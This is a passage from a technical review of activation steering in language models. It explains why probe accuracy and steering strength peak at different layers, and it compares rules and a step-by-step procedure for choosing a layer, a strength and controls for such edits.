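A model can also recover from steering as it writes. McKenzie and colleagues steered five models at every generated token towards topics unrelated to the question, such as body positions when the question was about probability. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. It restarted this way and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 responses, while the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart.

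Much of this self-correction is probably a reaction to the text the model has already written. When the experimenters gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. But the preceding text doesn't explain everything, because the steered model stayed on topic better after a natural correction than when it continued an on-topic passage of the same length. Setting 26 features to zero lowered the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, which suggests those features contribute to the corrections.

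This recovery happens over successive tokens, with the push applied at each one, so it is only indirect evidence that later layers undo an edit made earlier in the same forward pass. It also explains little of the gaps in the layer sweeps, since one of the models below 1% was Llama-3.1-8B, where truthfulness could be steered at layer 10 but hardly at all at layer 28. The measure counts only corrections that the model puts into words, so unstated recovery may be more common.

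### Information that moves between tokens

Attention copies information from one token to another, after which later layers may no longer use the original copy. When that happens, a probe on the original token stays accurate because nothing removes the information there, but editing that token no longer affects the output. Huang and Chang saw this in the final layers of their counting network, where only the CLS token feeds the classifier. Geiger and colleagues report a similar pattern in BERT, where importance for the answer concentrates on the CLS token in later layers because the classifier takes its input from there.

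This explanation is a version of the reader account in which the readers are at particular tokens, but it makes a different prediction about late edits. If the information has moved to another token, an edit there should still work at a layer where an edit at the source token fails. If the readers have already run, an edit along the concept's direction should fail at every token. A sweep over layers at one fixed token can't distinguish these cases.

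### The strength needed at each depth

In the linear example, a later push needs to be stronger to have the same effect because fewer readers remain after it. Moving the score by 0.5 takes a push of 0.5 after layer 4, 1 after layer 5, 2.5 after layer 6 and 5 after layer 7. A researcher who tested every layer at one fixed strength would conclude that the late layers can't be steered, although a push ten times as strong would work there.

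In *CLaS-Bench*, steering the language required stronger pushes at later layers. A probe for the language exceeded 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. The best steering layer was before layer 14 with a weak push and around layer 20 with a strong one. The strong push made the text incoherent at early layers but did not reduce its quality at late ones.

Steering could work less well at late layers for a simpler reason than having fewer later components left to read the change. *CLaS-Bench* used vectors of a fixed length, so if activations are longer at later layers, the same vector changes them proportionally less. Scaling the vector to the length of the activation removes this effect. The truthfulness sweep did this, and steering still collapsed at late layers, so length isn't the whole explanation for that concept.

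Early edits also work over a narrower range of strengths. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), summarizing the strength sweeps from AxBench, reports that stronger edits at later layers kept making the concept more present in the text, while at earlier layers its presence rose and then fell. Instruction-following fell steadily with strength for every method. An early edit passes through more layers, each trained on ordinary activations, so an edit that is too strong can do damage in more places. Testing all layers at a single strength would therefore make early layers look worse than they are if that strength is high, and late layers if it is low.

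### Correlates and saturated probes

The remaining explanations concern the probe. It may detect something that usually accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, a probe meant to detect refusal may instead detect harmfulness at the last token of a request. The probe is then most accurate at the layer where the correlate is easiest to read, and there is no reason to expect steering towards the target concept to work best there. The expertise result may have the same problem, because the probed model also generated the corpus, so the probe may partly detect the model's own writing patterns.

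If the probe has learned a correlate of the concept, steering along its direction should fail to change the target at every layer and every strength, and the probe's accuracy should fall sharply on examples where the concept and the correlate differ. If the probe has learned the concept itself but no later component reads that direction, accuracy on those examples should hold up, and steering should work at some earlier layer.

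The probe may also be too accurate to rank the layers. In Chameleon-7B, Zhang and colleagues found that a probe on the full activation had an accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers, while removing the vision direction mattered most at layer 5. The measured distance between the best layer for reading and the best layer for intervening would then depend on how the researcher breaks ties. Choosing the earliest layer would put the probe peak five layers before the causal one, and choosing the last would put it 26 layers after. A probe restricted to the vision direction was more informative, averaging 0.944 accuracy in layers 0 to 6 and 0.683 in layers 16 to 31, but it was still accurate over roughly the first half of the network and didn't single out layer 5.

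Saturation makes the distance between the peaks meaningless, but it doesn't explain why steering works so unevenly across layers with equal probe accuracy. A harder test, such as noisier examples or a probe with less training data, could reveal differences in accuracy between these layers. The original gap would be an artefact if the probe peak then moved to the layer where steering works best, but not if steering still varied tenfold across layers with similar probe scores.

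### Experiments that would separate the explanations

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) sets out a useful group of controls for this purpose. The experimenters compare a run on a correct prompt with a run on a shuffled one, and make three changes to the shuffled run at the final token:

- They replace the activation at one layer with the activation from the correct run. This tests whether the model's own target activation is enough at that site.
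- They make the same replacement at that layer and at every later one. If this works where the single replacement fails, later layers must be overriding it.
- They steer with a vector scaled to the natural difference between the two runs. If steering works only at a larger scale, its success says less about what the unedited model does.

They chose a task, layer and strength at which steering works well, so these controls explain successful steering but not differences between layers. Running the controls at every layer would address those differences, but the swap should exchange only the component along the concept's direction. Copying the whole stream at every token reproduces the rest of the other run exactly at any layer, because it also copies what earlier components have computed from the concept.

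| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Few readers remain | A late swap has little effect even at every token and every later layer, although the swapped component survives to the output |
| Information has moved to another token | A late swap fails at the original token and works at the destination token |
| Later layers undo the edit | The added component shrinks with depth, and repeating the swap at every later layer restores the effect |
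| The strength is wrong for the depth | The best layer changes with the strength, and a stronger push restores the effect at late layers with little damage to unrelated text |
| The probe reads a correlate | Accuracy drops on examples where the concept and the correlate differ, and no layer or strength changes the target |
| The probe is saturated | A harder test moves the probe-best layer to the steer-best layer |

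Several of these explanations could be true at once. Fading combined with missing readers produced the most realistic curves in the linear example, and a single-layer sweep measures only their combined effect. Truthfulness and sentiment in LLaMA would be good test cases because their probe curves are similar but their steering curves go in opposite directions after layer 14. The sentiment experiment would also need an outcome longer than one word. If late steering became weak when the model had to write a whole positive sentence, its success with single words would probably be due to the direct path to the next word.

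## How to choose a layer or head for intervention

For a model with 32 layers, testing every layer at eight steering strengths means running the steered model on a validation set 256 times for each new concept. Most shortcuts choose the layer first, which leaves only the eight strengths to test.

### The probe peak, the middle layer and patching

The two rules that take the least work are to steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate and to steer at the middle layer without measuring anything. In Sadeghi and Becker's six text cases, steering at the probe peak lost an average of 23% of the best available effect. Steering at the layer exactly halfway through each model, which their sweeps also include, would have lost an average of 25%. For truthfulness, the loss there would have been 57% in LLaMA, 6% in Qwen and 32% in Gemma, and for sentiment it would have been 2%, 51% and 0%. Choosing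 the layer by probe accuracy was therefore only slightly better on average, though it avoided the middle layer's two largest losses.

Steering at the middle layer fails in some settings. Billa steered Gemma-2-2B towards particular one-word answers in five kinds of task, and layer 13 of 26 had almost no effect in any of them. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) points out that testing only one layer can make steering look unreliable even when a strong intervention exists at another layer.

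Activation patching is more informative than either rule but takes more work. For a 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model, patching every token at every layer takes 640 runs per pair of prompts, and the method needs matched prompts and a short answer to score. It is most useful for finding the right token. It is less dependable for choosing a layer, since tracing a fact in GPT-J did not show where to edit it.

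### A predictor based on the logit lens

In April 2026, Billa proposed a score that requires neither steering nor a trained classifier. It applies the logit lens at layer l and counts how often the correct next word already ranks first:

A(l) = share of prompts i for which argmaxᵥ [ U · norm(hᵢ(l)) ]ᵥ = tᵢ

Here hᵢ(l) is the activation for prompt i, norm is the model's final normalisation step, U is the output matrix, v runs over the vocabulary and tᵢ is the correct word. One pass per prompt gives A at every layer. Billa estimates that steering at each layer of a 32-layer model takes about 30 times as much compute.

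The main experiments used five families of prompts with one-token answers: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word changes such as opposites, and analogies. For each family, Billa chose one target answer, such as "9". The steering vector was the average activation on prompts with that answer minus the average on the family's other prompts. Billa measured the effect as the rise in the target's probability after adding the vector to the activations on those other prompts.

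Across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation between A and the steering effect was 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the family. For three of the families on each of Gemma, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation was between 0.66 and 0.93 in all 12 cases. A and the steering effect both grow with depth, which inflates these correlations. After Billa controlled for layer number, the correlation pooled over the five families in Gemma fell from 0.78 to 0.51, and the correlation for geography alone was no longer significant.

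The next table compares rules for picking a layer in Gemma. Each number is the rise in the target word's probability from intervening at the chosen layer.

| Task | Best layer | Highest A | Next-to-last layer | Most accurate trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
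| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The logit lens found the best layer or one just as good every time. But always steering at the next-to-last layer did equally well in three of the five families, so much of the logit lens's success comes from late layers suiting these tasks. The steering vectors are also rough, since only three analogy prompts and four word-change prompts had the target answer.

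The trained probe did badly for sequences and geography but kept 87% of the best effect for arithmetic. Its accuracy of over 93% at every layer may not mean much. The probe may have been trained to separate the target prompts from the others, the same contrast used to compute the steering vectors. If so, a classifier that always answered "not the target" would score 88% for arithmetic, 90% for geography and 98% for sequences. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how common each class is.

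A trained probe may use any direction in an activation that separates the classes, including one that no later component reads. The logit lens, applied to the same activation, uses only the directions that the output matrix reads, so a high A means that the output matrix can already use the information. This is why A predicts steering well when the outcome is a single next word, which a late edit affects through the direct path to the output.

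The rule will probably fail when the best layer for intervention is early, because A was zero for roughly the first 70–80% of the layers in all four models. Sadeghi and Becker steered truthfulness best at layer 10 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a depth that would never have been chosen with the logit lens on such tasks. Hundia and colleagues also object that the rule needs a known correct token, which behaviours such as sycophancy lack. Billa suggests extensions to longer answers but has not tested them systematically.

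Billa also used the predictor to ask whether a concept can be steered at all. Across about two dozen two-way concepts, such as Europe against Asia, a concept's highest A at any layer correlated with its largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Many of these concepts had both a score and an effect near zero. Among those with A above 0.1, the correlation dropped to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Billa's rule of thumb is that steering with a mean difference will have almost no effect if A stays below 0.05 at every layer.

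Some individual concepts failed too. The contrast between even and odd numbers had a peak A of 0.27, but steering barely worked because the steering vector pointed at unrelated words, with "odd" ranked below 13,000th. Billa also lists "he" against "she" as a failure, with an effect of 0.012, but the same paper elsewhere gives 0.151, one of the largest effects in the set. For geography, A was highest at the last layer, where steering achieved 0.1% of the best effect. The perfect score in the table above depends on excluding that layer, where the logit lens often gives strange results.

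### Scores computed from the steering examples

Hundia and colleagues rank layers by d′, which measures how far apart the two classes are along the steering vector. Computing d′ requires only activations that the researcher already has. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the highest-ranked layers achieved most of the best gain with 5 or 15 steered tests instead of 110. For free-form replies, the result depended on which tokens the steering vector was computed from.

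| Source of the vector | Median recovery, top layer | Median recovery, best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the reply's tokens | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the reply | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the reply | 33% | 90% |

In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) found much less support for choosing a layer by class separation. They steered five Llama and Qwen models towards six personality traits and measured the probability of the matching yes-or-no answer. Steering at the single layer with the greatest separation beat steering at a random layer in only two of the five models. Averaged over the models, the probability was 75.3% without steering, 76.5% at the best-separated layer and 76.6% at a random one.

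The studies probably disagree partly because Nguyen and colleagues used a single intervention strength at every layer, while Hundia and colleagues tuned it for each layer, and partly because the gains were so small that no selection rule could have done very well. Still, a high d′ at one layer is not enough reason to skip testing others.

Nguyen and colleagues' own rule takes the difference between the two activations in each pair of examples. It scores a layer by the length of the shortest network of lines connecting these differences, so layers where the differences vary more score higher. They prove that more variation between examples, with the class averages held fixed, raises this score and lowers class separation. The proof doesn't explain why variation would make steering work, and an average vector should represent the pairs best when their differences are similar.

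Their main version won seven of 15 comparisons with LayerNavigator, an earlier method that combines separation with agreement in direction, lost seven and tied one. A second version, which ignores the lengths of the differences, won ten, with its largest gains in Qwen2.5-3B. For conscientiousness it chose layers 33 to 35, at the end of the network, and reached 84.9%, compared with 51.6% for LayerNavigator's layers 21 to 23. The outcome was a one-word answer, so these late edits may have shifted the word "Yes" or "No" without changing the persona much.

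Skipping steered tests saved little time in that setting. TopoSteer, which skips them, averaged 78.9% and took 8.4 minutes for all six tasks, while a method that learns its layers from steering results averaged 81.3% and took 15.9 minutes. The time saved matters more when each test requires generating long replies and having a judge grade them.

### A two-pass search

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) reduced the grid without a predictor. He steered four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Let B(α, l) be the average probability that a model steered at layer l with strength α gives to the one of two answers that shows the behaviour.

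1. The first pass scans every layer at strengths −1 and +1 and finds the layer where B(+1, l) − B(−1, l) is largest.
2. The second pass takes the nine layers centred on that one and tests each at −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.
3. The final layer is the one with the largest sum of the best gain in the positive direction and the best gain in the negative direction.

For 32 layers, the first pass takes 64 tests and the second takes 72, or 136 in total, compared with 256 for the full grid. The second pass repeats the tests at −1 and +1, so reusing the first-pass results would save another 18 tests.

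The search relies on the first pass finding the right region. A layer that needs a strength of 2 can look ineffective at 1, and if it is more than four layers from the first-pass peak, the second pass never tests it. This is a risk at late layers, which often need a stronger intervention. The search also scores layers higher if they work in both directions, which is unnecessary for someone who only wants to reduce a behaviour.

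The layers chosen for steering were 11–13 in Llama 2, 12–16 in Llama 3.1 and 13–15 in Mistral, which all have 32 layers, and 17–19 in Qwen2.5, which has 28. The middle layer would have been three to five layers too late in Llama 2 and three to five too early in Qwen2.5. In Llama 3.1 and Mistral, it would have matched the chosen layer for at most one behaviour and been one to four layers too late for the rest. Within each model, the layers chosen for the seven behaviours were close together, so a researcher who has already searched for one behaviour could reasonably start the next search near the layer found for the first.

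Selecting the layer and strength on validation data did not exaggerate the gains. Across 109 distinct settings, the average rise in the probability of the target answer was 0.125 on validation questions and 0.124 on new ones.

### Behaviour gained against capability lost

Raj fixed the layer first, then chose the strength under a limit on lost capability, measured as accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). He allowed a strength only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy stayed above −ε on all three benchmarks, with ε set to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Among the allowed strengths, including zero, he kept the one with the largest behavioural gain and retested it on new questions.

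| Allowed loss | Non-zero strengths chosen, out of 56 | Of those, behaviour and capability limits both held on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point limit, the behavioural gain held up in 23 of the 24 cases, but the capability limit held in only nine. Sampling noise accounts for some of these failures. If an edit changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with no net loss, the interval still extends about 1.1 points to either side of zero, so a harmless edit could fail. Raj notes that the strictest limit is sensitive to this uncertainty.

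Other abilities got worse even when results on three benchmarks stayed within the limit. At the 3-point limit, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell by 10.2 points. The maths test had only 64 questions, and the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 settings.

The order of the two choices rules out a layer with slightly less behavioural gain and much less damage, because capability plays no part in choosing the layer. Depth also affects side effects. When Raj steered one behaviour and measured another, with equal strength relative to activation length, the average change was about 0.036 near a relative depth of 0.42 and at most 0.016 at the other six depths he tested. Most of the chosen layers in the three 32-layer models lie close to 0.42, so steering may change other behaviours most at the layers where it works well.

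### The rules compared

The table counts steered tests for 32 layers and eight strengths.

| Rule | Steered tests | Other cost | Best evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe peak | 8 | A probe at every layer | Average loss of 23% in six text cases | Layers that read equally well can differ tenfold in steering |
| Middle layer | 8 | None | Average loss of 25% in the same cases | Almost no effect on one-word facts |
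| Patching | 8 | A run per token, layer and prompt pair | Finds tokens that affect the answer | The strongest layer may not be the best one to edit |
| Logit lens | 8 | One pass per prompt | Best or near-best layer in five tasks | Concepts with no single answer word |
| Highest d′, one or three layers | 8 or 24 | None | Median recovery of 83% or 97% | A similar score did no better than random layers in *TopoSteer* |
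| Two-pass search | 136 | None | Gains held on new questions | Can miss layers that need a strong push |
| Full grid | 256 | None | Tests every combination | Overstates the gain if the same data select and report it |

For most purposes, the two-pass search is the best default because it measures what the researcher wants to change. When each test takes a lot of time or compute, a sensible compromise is to test the three layers with the highest d′, plus the middle layer and one late layer as a check on d′.

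A model with 1,024 attention heads, each tested at eight strengths, has 8,192 combinations to test, so researchers need to rank the heads and test a shortlist. Ranking heads by their effect on the output has usually worked better than ranking them by probe accuracy, but the difference varies by task. A comparison of the two methods should also include random heads from the same layers.

### A procedure

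1. Split the examples into three sets, one to compute vectors, one to choose the site and strength, and one to report the result. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that choosing layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B after seeing good results there could introduce bias.
2. Choose the reading site and the intervention site separately. The probe's best layer is the right place to monitor the concept, and a search with steered outputs decides where to edit.
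3. Compute the mean difference afresh at every candidate layer. For free-form text, average over the tokens of the reply.
4. Set the strength relative to the activation's length. Raj divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the activation at that layer. Sadeghi and Becker's choices, a tenth for LLaMA and Qwen and a hundredth for Gemma, are reasonable starting points.
5. Run the two-pass search, with a wider range of strengths in the first pass if late layers are plausible.
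6. Compare the surviving layers at the same side effect, for instance by interpolating each layer's results to a fixed KL divergence on neutral text. Check separately any ability that the application depends on.
7. At the chosen setting, test about 20 random vectors of the same length. Also test vectors computed after randomly swapping the two labels within pairs.
8. If the effect of a single layer fades before the output, try a block of neighbouring layers, each with its own vector and a smaller push. Test the block itself, because adding up single-layer effects can be misleading.
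9. Report the result on the third set, and read a sample of the generated text.

The swapped-label vectors in step 7 are a harder control than random vectors. Raj's steering vectors beat nearly all the random vectors in 96% of settings, but nearly all the swapped-label vectors in only 72% (53% for Llama 3.1). A swapped-label vector can keep a large component along the real direction, with either sign, so it sometimes steers the model by chance.

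Editing more layers, a common response to a weak effect, can make results worse. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026), editing neurons in all 36 layers lowered accuracy from 31.56% to 29.41%, while editing only the 21 layers that had helped on validation data raised it to 32.92%. Nguyen and colleagues recomputed the vectors after each added layer to account for the earlier edits, which changed the results but did not consistently improve them.

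### What a probe can still do

A probe can exclude layers where the concept is absent. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) steers only at layers where the steering vector, used as a classifier, has an F1 score above 0.7. *RAPTOR* (2026) skips layers where the probe's accuracy is below a threshold, which can reduce unnecessary edits while preserving the overall success rate. *Selective Steering* (2026) steers only at layers where the two classes' average activations have opposite signs along the steering direction.

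These filters are lenient. The least accurate truthfulness probe in the LLaMA sweep, at layer 4, had an AUROC of 0.886. That corresponds to about 80% accuracy if the scores are normally distributed, so an accuracy threshold of 0.7 would probably have kept all ten layers, including two where steering did almost nothing. Such a filter can remove early layers, but it can't rank the rest. It also suits only vectors computed at the layer where they are applied, because a vector taken from a later layer can work at a layer where the concept isn't readable yet.

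Probe accuracy and steering effect sometimes peak at the same layer, as they did for speaker age in HuBERT. A researcher who has measured both and found the peaks within a layer of each other has good reason to stop searching.

### Signs of a wrong choice

The most basic sign of a wrong site is that the intervention has no more effect than adding a random vector of the same length. The problem may also be the vector, so it is worth trying another, such as one from a neighbouring layer, before giving up on the site.

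The second sign is incoherent text. At an early layer, text may stay coherent only within a narrow range of strengths, so a lower strength or a later layer may fix the problem. Incoherence can also be mistaken for success. Hundia and colleagues found that a judge may score nonsense as hallucination, so they accepted a setting only if more than 28 of 32 replies were reasonably fluent. In Raj's experiments, 12 of 288 sets of replies included a reply that was still unfinished at the 4,096-token limit. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 when it was steered away from refusal or towards hallucination.

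The third sign is that steering changes the one token the experiment scores but leaves the rest of the reply unchanged. This is easy to miss because the chosen metric improves. Bajwa and Poesio found this for deception, where the model's YES or NO verdict changed but its written replies barely did. Raj took settings that had passed on two-choice questions and asked a judge to score the free-form replies they produced from 0 to 4.

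| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended when the model was steered in either direction. Hallucination rose whichever way the model was steered, which looks more like general damage than control. A layer chosen using two-choice answers also needs to be tested on full replies. If the effect disappears there, the search has to start again, this time measuring the effect on full replies.
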